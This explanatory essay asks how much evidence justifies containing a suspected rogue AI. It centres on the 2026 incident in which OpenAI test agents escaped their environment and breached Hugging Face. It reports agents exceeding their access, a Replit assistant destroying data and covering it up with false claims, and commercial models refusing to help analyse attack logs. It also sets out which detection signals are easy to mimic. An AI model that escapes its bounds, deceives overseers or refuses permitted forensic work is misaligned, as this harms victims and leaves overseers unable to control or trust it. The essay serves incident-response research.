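# How much evidence is needed to act against a suspected rogue AI before confirmation

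## What it means to act before confirmation

Acting before confirmation means cutting off an AI system that seems to be out of human control before anyone has established that it is. Most such systems are AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. They write and run code, log in to other machines and use passwords much as an employee would. Agents have already reached systems that nobody sent them to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that an agent under test at OpenAI left its closed research environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although it had no legitimate basis for accessing even the open internet.

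An engineer on the night shift at a cloud provider might notice a rented machine probing other companies' networks. The machine has asked for forty more machines and is sending out a file about the size of a large model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough hardware could use to run the model elsewhere. The customer does not answer the phone. The customer's staff could probably confirm or rule out a rogue AI within a few hours by reading the agent's logs, but if the suspicion is right, that may be long enough for a copy to start up in another country. If the suspicion is wrong, shutting down the machine would take down a paying customer's business, or perhaps a security firm's authorised test.

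Responders have little time in such cases, and confirmation comes slowly. Participants at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) says that AI also makes it harder to work out who is behind an attack.

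The engineer is dealing with a *suspected rogue AI*, meaning an AI system that some evidence suggests is acting harmfully outside any authorised person's control, but nobody has yet established this. A *containment measure* is anything the engineer does to limit the system, from suspending one account to disconnecting a network. The *evidentiary threshold* is the strength of evidence that a given measure requires. *Confirmation* is a finding, by someone able to check the technical record, that the suspicion is correct.

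A decision about whether to act before confirmation can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a containment measure taken on a mistaken suspicion, as when a bank blocks a customer's card because of a purchase they made on holiday abroad. A *miss* is a real case in which nobody acts in time. Given the same evidence, a rule that produces fewer false alarms will usually produce more misses, and vice versa.

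*Pre-authorisation* is permission, given in advance, to take a stated measure when stated conditions hold, so that part of the decision is made before the emergency. A school caretaker, for example, may be allowed to empty the building whenever the fire alarm sounds, without ringing the head first. Saul (2026), who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers through security incidents, told the NIST workshop that firms should draw up a decision tree for containment before an incident. It should cover what they can isolate without breaking their own production systems, and the consequences of doing nothing. States can prepare in a similar way. Chatham House, the London policy institute, points to crisis protocols that international organisations can activate without waiting for governments to agree.

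### Four claims inside the word "confirmed"

People who want confirmation before they act may be asking for any of four things:

1. Harmful activity is under way.
2. An AI agent is carrying it out.
3. No authorised person controls that agent.
4. A particular model or operator is the source.

The victim of an intrusion can often establish the first claim from its own logs. Whether an AI agent is at work is harder to tell from outside, since a criminal with good scripts may leave much the same traces. The victim's logs may contain no evidence for the third claim, because an agent directed by a hostile state and one that has escaped its operator can break into a server in exactly the same way. Telling them apart requires a record of instructions that somebody else holds. The last claim is one of *attribution*, which means identifying the system, operator or state behind an activity.

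Even the meaning of "uncontrolled" is open to dispute. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident by "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. Suppose an agent obeys commands that an outsider hid in a web page, an attack called prompt injection. This is not a control incident under the agencies' definition, because an adversary directed the agent, even though no authorised person controls it.

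Whether an agent left its task unprompted or was hijacked hardly matters to someone deciding whether to cut its connection. It matters more to a developer deciding whether to pause every other agent that runs on the same model. An agent that left its task unprompted is a reason to worry about the others, while a hijacked agent is first a reason to look for whoever planted the commands, though the others may well fall for the same trick. Asking the agent will not settle which happened. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on logs that the receiving system writes.

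Different measures require evidence for different claims. A network owner needs evidence only for the first claim to block an intruder, because the block works the same way whether the intruder is a teenager, an intelligence service or a program. Shutting down a named model requires attribution, because shutting down the wrong one cuts off its users while the attack continues. It also helps to know whether someone is directing the model. If a customer is, closing that customer's account may end the attack without affecting other users.

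### From one blocked account to a power cut

Containment measures run from the narrow and reversible to the broad and barely reversible, and different organisations hold the switches.

| Measure | Who can take it | What it rests on | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an attacking address or account | The network under attack | Harmful activity | One user loses access until someone lifts the block |
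| Stop one agent and revoke its passwords and keys | The developer or firm that runs it | This agent has left its task | Some hours of lost work |
| Suspend a customer's rented machines | The cloud provider | Harmful activity from those machines | The customer's services go down |
| Withdraw a named model from all users | Its developer, perhaps on a state's order | The model is the source, and closing one account would not be enough | Every user loses the model |
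| Cut traffic on a route or between regions | Carriers, the companies that transport internet traffic for others, perhaps on a state's order | Harmful activity too widespread to stop at its sources | Everyone on the route loses service |
| Shut down power or production | The state, through the operators | An uncontrolled AI that threatens more than the shutdown would destroy | Deaths and damage that nobody can reverse |

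Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts a similar range of actions into three classes. Class 0 covers targeted steps, up to the disruption of a single data centre. Class 1 covers the shutdown of whole cloud regions, broad cuts to networks and the recall of autonomous robots. Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, which would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too large for a single data centre would usually involve many agents acting together or copies in many places, so there may be few options between disrupting one data centre and disrupting a great many.

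A broader measure does not always require responders to establish everything a narrower one does. A narrow measure works only if the responder knows where the agent is running and what it can reach. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at the NIST workshop noted that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to many tools and connected services, and they wanted more work on containment through the agent's credentials and permissions. Responders who don't know the agent's location and reach turn to broader measures. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend entire systems unnecessarily. Gruetzemacher goes further and expects that indiscriminate disruption of infrastructure may prove necessary, because responders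 may be unable to identify the machines the AI depends on.

Cutting a region's networks does not require attribution, since it is the option left when attribution has failed. But it requires much firmer evidence that the danger is real and that nobody can call the agent off, because a mistake would harm everyone who uses those networks. So the less responders know about where the AI is, the broader the measure they need, and the more certain they ought to be before they take it. I doubt any rule can remove this problem entirely, but good records of which agents run where would reduce it.

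Knowledge is also scattered among those who can act. A developer can read an agent's instructions and outputs. A cloud provider sees accounts, machines and bills, and a network carrier sees mostly traffic. The state may be able to order all of them to act, but it relies heavily on them for information.

### What the response plans require by way of proof

Several groups have drafted plans for responding to an AI that escapes control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, finds that no clear thresholds exist for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also finds that detection relies on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. The study recommends that governments, with developers and others,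 agree on a definition and a set of criteria for detection, and that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols. These recommendations are sensible, but they don't give officials a threshold they could apply now.

In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues try to supply the missing definition of loss of control. They rate scenarios by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), then sort them into three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The researchers want a sharper definition partly because a vague one encourages people to raise false alarms.

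The scale is useful for deciding what to prepare for, but much less useful in the first hour. It grades outcomes, and the same odd traffic from a rented machine could be the start of a Deviation or of something far worse. Stix and colleagues also call for emergency response plans that are "easy-to-enact", which is hard to reconcile with the worry about false alarms unless the plans specify what evidence is enough to start them.

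*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*) works from the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. It assigns developers to restrict access to a dangerous model, and companies that supply computing power to watch for signs that an AI is copying itself and suspend its access to hardware. It does not specify how strong the signs must be for either task.

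The thresholds that Zhang and colleagues discuss apply to a different kind of decision. A developer tests a model for a dangerous capability and, if the model has it, adds the safeguards it has promised. The test shows what the model could do, and the developer can repeat it until satisfied. Someone watching an attack has to judge what an unknown system is doing right now from whatever traces it leaves. Zhang and colleagues themselves compare their proposals to building codes that prevent fires rather than to fire escapes.

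Gruetzemacher comes closest to a theory of acting early, and divides containment into two kinds. *Circuit-breakers* are automatic, set up before the incident, and quick to reset. He models them on the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall fast, the standards that disconnect parts of a power grid when its frequency strays too far from normal, and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. They suit accidents, such as many agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow. *Escalatory measures* suit an AI that is working against its overseers. Officials authorise each step, with more senior officials approving more severe ones, and keep the measures in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

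Verification in that scheme matters mostly at the end, when officials decide whether to lift the measures. A measure that lapses unless someone confirms the suspicion works the opposite way. For Class 2, however, Gruetzemacher wants "extremely high-confidence verification" before anyone acts, and concedes in a footnote that it may not come quickly. More generally, the threshold for each class should be roughly proportional to the damage the measures themselves would cause. That gives an idea of how bad an incident must be, but doesn't specify how sure anyone must be that it is real.

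Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the paper's scope but maintains that the response should still work when they work poorly. However, someone still has to choose between the two kinds of containment based on whether the AI is working against people or malfunctioning, which is one of the hardest things to establish early on. Gruetzemacher lists this difficulty among the paper's limitations.

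The comparison with stock exchanges is also imperfect. Exchanges halt trading when an index falls by a set amount. Some signs of a runaway agent would be measurable in the same way, such as an account starting more than a set number of machines in an hour, but no measurement shows whether an authorised person is in control. An automatic trigger can therefore respond to the activity, and a person still has to work out who or what is causing it.

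The American agencies' practices of October 2026 come closer to a working rule. Developers should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failures of control, and monitors that go down or show tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They should stop the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones. A monitoring outage can therefore be enough reason to stop an agent, even though it isn't evidence of harm. Humans should verify the key facts, with a cross-check by models from a different family, and nobody should restart the agents until someone has verified that containment works, according to National Law Review.

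Such a low threshold is reasonable because the developer is stopping its own agent. The developer already knows that an AI is involved and which model, and a false alarm wastes some computing time. Mitiga's co-founder complained in TechRadar that the practices address the laboratories and leave out the organisations whose systems the agents enter. A hospital that finds such an agent on its network cannot pause the model or read its instructions, and may not know whom to call.

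## How long identification took in the incidents of 2026

For about a week in July 2026, Hugging Face was in much the same position as that hospital. An AI agent had got into its systems, and the company did not know whose it was. The agent came from OpenAI, which was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI did not know that its agents had reached Hugging Face. Both companies have since published dated records of the attack, so we can work out fairly closely who knew what, and when.

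### Warnings inside OpenAI

The earliest sign in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of 26 August dates from 20 April, when agents first saved a file on an internal server that supplied them with software. In May they began using the server to leave one another messages. Around 26 May an internal team noticed some of this, along with internet access that the agents should not have had. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, point to this date, more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

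On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, so they knew that the agents were OpenAI's own and which test they came from, more than Hugging Face would know nearly three weeks later. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The server failed late on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

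OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It adds that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July how significant the agents' messages were. An internal team had seen such messages in May, but its knowledge had not reached those leaders. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had given executives a more general warning months earlier, saying that nobody was monitoring models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible.

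*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes how OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June was one that it failed to act on. The responders had identified the activity but decided that it did not justify stopping the test. ExploitGym asks agents to attack things, so a network scan from one of its runs may have looked like expected behavior. Faster identification would not have changed the responders' decision, but requiring less evidence to stop a test might have.

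### What Hugging Face did without a culprit

The first agent action that Hugging Face recovered was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, on a machine outside its network. According to OpenAI's table of events, the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July. The last recovered action came at 14:14 that day, after the cutoff, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

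The moment of detection is harder to fix. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places it "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. If so, Hugging Face contained the intrusion less than a day after detecting it. The stage before detection was slower. According to noze, several security tools had picked up signs of the intrusion, but nobody raised their priority or connected them while the attack was running. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

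By 16 July the company had taken several steps that did not require knowing who was responsible. It had closed the flaws that let the agents in, removed their foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It had also hired outside forensic specialists, reported the incident to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

Whenever the response team doubted that a machine was clean, it rebuilt the machine without waiting for confirmation. The agents had scattered code from the test across Hugging Face's systems, and the team struggled to tell it apart from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), reports that the team rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure. This is a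 very low threshold, but a sensible one for a company acting on its own property. Rebuilding a clean machine wastes some work, but that is better than leaving a compromised one running and possibly letting the intruder back in.

By 16 July, Hugging Face had established two of the four claims that people may mean by "confirmed": somebody was attacking it, and an AI agent was carrying out the attack. It said it did not know which model was behind the agent, and suggested either a commercial model that someone had prompted into bypassing its safeguards or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The agents were in fact running on OpenAI's models, inside a test run by OpenAI. Hugging Face also wrote of an "attacker" throughout, as almost any victim would.

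Hugging Face wanted AI models to help it read a log of more than 17,000 agent actions, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. Anyone trying to confirm a future incident should expect the same obstacle. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model it could run on its own hardware, and says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

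### The match of 20 July

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch before either knew that they had the same problem. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, dates this contact to 16 July. The 17 July date comes from OpenAI's later written report, which is probably more reliable.

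Meanwhile, the agents were still active. Hugging Face had shut them out of its own systems but could not stop them at their source. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later, when they had not yet seen any sign of a link to Hugging Face.

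The link between the two incidents emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found credentials for Hugging Face in files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI concluded that the two incidents were probably one, and said so publicly the next day.

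Each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server somewhere in its records but could not see what OpenAI's agents were doing. OpenAI had the agents' own files but no reason to connect them with a break-in it had read about. Once the two companies compared details, they made the match in less than a day.

The match also depended partly on luck. According to OpenAI's report, the activity that set off the alert of 19 July had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not interfered with OpenAI's own infrastructure that Sunday, something else would have had to prompt the match. Hugging Face might have made it through the server name, though perhaps not as quickly. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert, but Hugging Face's half of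 the evidence was needed to show what the activity had led to.

OpenAI could take some measures only after it had identified the models as its own. On 20 July it blocked all runs of ExploitGym and severely restricted the network access of its research systems. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work that used the family of research models chiefly responsible and locked away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. Another version from the same family turned up on 29 July, and OpenAI shut that down too. So even a cooperative developer that had identified its own models took between three and nine days to stop them all.

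The stop on 19 July falls between the two groups. OpenAI knew that the agents were its own and were misbehaving on its infrastructure. This was enough to halt the test, and OpenAI did not need to know that they had attacked anyone else. It only had to act on its own alert, which it had not done three weeks earlier.

The first independent account came on 26 August, when METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published their investigation. That was 37 days after the match and 44 days after Hugging Face cut off the agents.

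### What later corrections changed

Attribution kept changing after 20 July. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July and then revised it. The original version, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian), said that the agents had used a test environment "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure". The provider was Modal, which rents out computing power. The corrected version, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), says that a user of the provider was hosting the environment. Modal's own platform was never compromised; the agents had used an application that one of its customers had left open to the internet.

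Someone acting quickly on the first version might have treated Modal as compromised and blocked its traffic, cutting off all its customers because one had left an application unprotected. The corrected version supports a much narrower containment step, suspending a single account.

According to a further correction on 30 July, neither the maintainers of ExploitGym nor their infrastructure had any part in OpenAI's test. Dubach adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an unknown third party had set up the exposed application and labelled it CyberGym, the name of another benchmark. Anyone who relied on the label would have contacted the wrong people.

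Hugging Face also corrected its wording on how long the attack lasted. The whole campaign ran for about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems. Dubach points out that the duration determines how far back investigators look in their logs. An investigator who used the shorter figure would miss the two days in which the agents were preparing.

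Some differences between the accounts remain. In Hugging Face's timeline, as noze summarises it, the agents were running commands with full control of the outside machine by 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table lists them first running code there at 08:30 and gaining full control at 11:34. These seem to be the same events, but the times differ by between four and eight hours. The discrepancy hardly affects the story of what happened, but it would matter under a rule with a deadline of only a few hours.

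### The delays side by side

ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack* (2026) records that other AI companies later disclosed incidents of their own. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these tests to April. The announcement came three to four months after that test, so Anthropic took at most that long to identify its own models.

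In June, OpenAI agents reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August, and the Australian government in September. Because only the months are available, the delays can be estimated only roughly and deserve less weight than the Hugging Face figures.

| Case | Interval | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
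| Hugging Face | First recovered action to containment | 9 July, 02:28 | 13 July, by 14:14 | About 4.5 days |
| Hugging Face | Entry into its systems to containment | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July, by 14:14 | About 2.5 days |
| Hugging Face | Detection to containment | Probably 13 July | 13 July | Probably under a day |
| Hugging Face | Containment to attribution | 13 July | 20 July | About 7 days |
| Hugging Face | Attribution to independent account | 20 July | 26 August | 37 days |
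| OpenAI, same incident | Renewed internet access to the alert that led to a stop | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| OpenAI, same incident | Alert to first stop | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | About 5.5 hours |
| OpenAI, same incident | Alert to attribution | 19 July, 12:03 | 20 July | 12 to 36 hours |
| OpenAI, same incident | Attribution to shutdown of the models | 20 July | 23 to 29 July | 3 to 9 days |
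| Anthropic | Earliest test involved to public disclosure | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Medicare portal | Access to OpenAI's learning of it | June | August | 1 to 3 months |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's learning of it to the government's | August | September | Up to 2 months |

### Could anyone have confirmed it within hours?

Suppose a rule had allowed some wider measure against the agents when Hugging Face cut them off, but the measure would lapse after 72 hours unless someone confirmed the suspicion. It would have lapsed on the afternoon of 16 July, the day Hugging Face said publicly that it did not know which model had attacked it. With a 24-hour limit, it would have lapsed on 14 July.

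The time needed for confirmation depends on what the rule required someone to confirm. Hugging Face could show within three days, and quite possibly within one, that an AI agent had attacked it. That would have been enough to keep blocking the addresses and accounts that the agents were using. Nobody could have shown at that point that the agents were out of control, because OpenAI held the records and was not yet looking. A measure that depended on showing this would have had to wait about a week.

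The same rule seems much more workable when applied to OpenAI, which took between 12 and 36 hours to go from alert to attribution. It would have met a two-day limit and might have met a one-day limit. It would have missed a six-hour limit, although it had begun stopping the test by the six-hour mark.

The process could probably go faster, because nobody had the job of confirming anything. Hugging Face had no list of developers to call and no agreed way of sending them the stolen credentials and server names it had found. When OpenAI got in touch, it did so as a worried customer. If Hugging Face had been able to send its evidence to every large developer's security team on 13 July, identification might have taken a day or two instead of a week, depending mostly on how long it took to decode the agents' logs. The 37 days to an independent account are an even poorer guide to what is possible,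 because METR and Redwood were explaining the agents' behaviour in detail and nobody had asked them for a quick yes or no.

OpenAI argues that better monitoring would have helped even more. It says that a system it has since deployed, which reads the reasoning that models write down as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim about its own product after the fact, and outsiders cannot easily test it. An alert also achieves little if the person who receives it decides to let the test continue, as happened on 27 June. OpenAI says it is also building a tool that automatically ends a test when the staff it has paged do not respond within a short time. This is more promising because it makes stopping the default, at least for a developer's own experiments.

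OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, and the agents did most of their damage at Hugging Face over a weekend. With so few cases, this may be coincidence, but a confirmer who works office hours could not have met a 24-hour deadline for any of them.

In other respects the July incident was an easy case. OpenAI was running the agents on its own systems, had kept their files, called the victim without being asked and admitted responsibility within a day of the match. A criminal group would have done none of this. If a model had copied itself to rented machines and was running there unsupervised, there would be no developer's log to consult. Even an honest developer might hesitate if an admission could lead to prosecution. Schneier asks why OpenAI is not facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and suggests that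 the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. The more people who share that view, the more a developer's lawyers will want to review the evidence before the company contacts a victim.

The table also leaves out the cases likely to have the longest delays, because it includes only incidents whose source has been identified. While reviewing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services, and a few more during other tests, and it promised to notify the owners of those services. Some owners may not have known until OpenAI told them. An intrusion may never be traced to its source if no developer looks for it and no victim notices it.

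## Grading the evidence that an AI is out of control

Most suspected cases will probably need evidence from more than one observer, as the match of 20 July did. Some of the signs each observer can see are far stronger evidence than others.

### What each observer can see

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research group Arcadia Impact, gives the fullest account of the traces that an uncontrolled AI might leave. It appeared on 23 June, less than three weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The researchers interviewed 14 unnamed experts in security, AI safety and investigation to find out how much an outsider could detect from open sources, meaning information that anyone can collect without secret access or legal powers.

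A developer that runs its model on its own servers is best placed to see what an agent is doing. Every step of the agent's reasoning reaches those servers as a request, and the developer can log the request, the answer and the tools the agent called. One interviewee suggested looking for an agent that saves its work less often while running code continuously. However, some developers let business customers switch logging off. If the agent works on a customer's computer, as Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code can, much of the record of what it did stays on that computer. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, the developer has no log.

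An agent that hosts its own model needs a lot of hardware, so its cloud provider may detect it from a sudden rise in the use of AI chips. An agent that sends its requests to a developer's model is much cheaper to run. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active one might produce five million tokens (fragments of words) a day for about $75. Few large companies would notice that amount on a cloud bill, and an agent using stolen computing power would add nothing to its own bill.

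The interviewees had the most confidence in monitoring traffic to the internet addresses where companies serve their models. The most capable models need at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, so relatively few companies serve them, and an agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of those companies. A cybersecurity director called this monitoring "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". A carrier could do some of it too, because it can see which addresses a machine contacts, when and how often, although encryption hides the content.

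Many legitimate programs also contact the same addresses. Bollinger and colleagues accept that traffic volume is not a reliable signal by itself, and that only unusual scale or timing stands out. Traffic to these addresses is good evidence that a machine is using AI, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone controls that AI.

A victim can study the intruder's commands and route for warning signs. One is a burst of requests to parts of a system that people rarely use. Another is that the intruder repairs the flaw it came in through, which keeps other attackers out. Bollinger and colleagues see no direct parallel to this repair in human attacks. That seems too strong, since criminal groups have also closed holes behind them to keep rivals off a machine.

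Public reports are plentiful but hard to interpret. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users had shared online. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold. Bollinger and colleagues point out that these are odd outputs in transcripts, not evidence of AI systems operating by themselves. People are also more likely to share a strange conversation than a dull one, so the figures don't give the rate of such behaviour in ordinary use. Some public evidence may be staged. One social network advertised itself as being for AI agents only, but later analysis suggested that humans ran or directed many of the accounts.

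### Which traces are worth most

Bollinger and colleagues rate 12 traces by how easily an analyst could detect them and how much they would reveal. Five get the top rating for value:

- transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient behaviour;
- work far more thorough than the task requires, or great skill spent on a trivial target;
- traffic to the addresses that serve AI models;
- plausible explanations that hide how much an AI is really doing;
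- unexpected outside connections, or copies spreading across machines.

Only the first two are also rated highly feasible to detect. The last is hard to detect from open sources but would be much easier with regulatory access to private records. The study gives two slightly different lists of its top three priorities, and user transcripts come first in both.

Continuous activity at an inhuman pace is the only trace rated low in value, because it is "easily mimicked". One agent worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which no person could do, but a future agent could keep office hours and simulate a lunch break. The sign is also weak because ordinary backup scripts run all night.

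The three experts interviewed about behaviour thought excessive thoroughness was much more informative. Human attackers have limited time and energy, so they tend to do the minimum. One expert said that a person might disguise a single function, while an autonomous AI would disguise the entire codebase. All three considered such output patterns the most reliable way to distinguish an autonomous AI from one that a person is directing.

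This is the judgement of three people, and nobody had tested it on a real incident when the study came out. The reasoning also has a gap, because an agent working for a criminal would presumably be just as thorough as one that nobody controls. Thoroughness is therefore better evidence that an agent is at work than that nobody controls it. Much of the list has the same limitation. These traces mostly support the second of the four claims that "confirmed" covers, but a decision about a runaway AI often depends on the third.

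Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources alone cannot reveal a loss of control as it happens or establish one with much certainty. The most informative records are often private, as they were in the July attack. A public report therefore gives someone with only hours to decide good reason to call the people who hold those records, but little reason to cut anyone off.

Automatic alarms won't solve the problem soon. A security engineer in the study said "we never really succeeded at that" about years of attempts to flag abnormal activity automatically. Rules written by people to catch known attacks have worked better, but agents increasingly write new tools for each job, so these rules have fewer familiar patterns to match.

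### Seven indicators and a scale of warning levels

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February report for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrow a method that American intelligence developed during the Cold War. Analysts decide in advance what an enemy would do before an attack, then watch for it. An *indicator* is a behaviour to watch for, and an *indication* is a documented case of it. The report proposes seven indicators:

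- *Scheming*: pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate.
- *Manipulation*: exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- *Deception*: creating false beliefs, by lying or by leaving things out.
- *Self-preservation*: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- *Unauthorised resource acquisition*: obtaining access, computing power or human help beyond what the system may have.
- *Goal misgeneralisation*: competently pursuing the wrong goal, because training never exposed the difference.
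- *Model and behaviour drift*: gradually losing safe behaviour after release.

Some signs that an AI is out of control are very hard for outsiders to observe. Unauthorised resource acquisition is the most visible, since it can involve unexpected connections and attempts to take data. Establishing scheming usually requires comparing the model's reasoning with its actions, or its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. Drift becomes apparent only when someone compares records over a long period.

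The report then defines warning levels from 0 to 5. Most of the criteria describe AI in general, but from level 3 up, some describe a single system or case.

| Level | Criteria about AI in general | Criteria about one system or case |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere | None |
| 1, low | Indications only in research and controlled tests | None |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator | None |
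| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different uses; indications become more frequent or sophisticated | Two or more indicators in the same system or context |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use; measurable harm | Three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrections do not work, and harm occurs at scale | A system has pursued misaligned goals by itself, with effects spreading through connected systems |

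One of the report's own cases suggests that an official could not use these levels to decide when to act against a particular system. In 2025 a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it not to change anything. It created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion, then falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case, but also describe it as isolated and quickly contained.

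The wording of level 4 doesn't make clear whether meeting one criterion is enough or all must be met. If one is enough, officials would act far too readily. The Replit case alone would have put the whole world at "severe", because it involved three indicators, concealment and real damage. If all must be met, officials would act far too late, because no single case could reach level 4 without widespread incidents elsewhere.

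In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma uses another test to separate level 3 from level 4: whether the situation can, in theory, be reversed. The Replit case falls below level 4 by that test. Reversibility is a better guide to urgency than a count of indicators, but it is harder to judge in the first hour.

Level 5 requires that corrective measures be ineffective. Nobody can know that until someone has tried them, so this criterion can't be grounds for the first attempt.

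A general warning level doesn't show whether a particular AI is out of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare their scale to the United Kingdom's terrorism threat levels. A high threat level may justify putting more guards at railway stations, but not arresting a particular passenger. Similarly, a high AI warning level could justify keeping more responders on call, and it might make a given alert somewhat more credible. They take no position in their report on the current level, so an official would have to decide who sets it before using the scale.

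The individual indications are more promising as triggers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that in cybersecurity an indication or set of indications can trigger a specific response. A rule for one account could work this way if it listed events that someone can observe.

### What else could explain the same signs

Bollinger and colleagues observe that investigators of a suspected rogue AI first have to ask what it is, rather than who did it as in an ordinary intrusion, and that existing methods of investigation aren't designed for this question. Investigators should check five other explanations before concluding that an AI is out of control.

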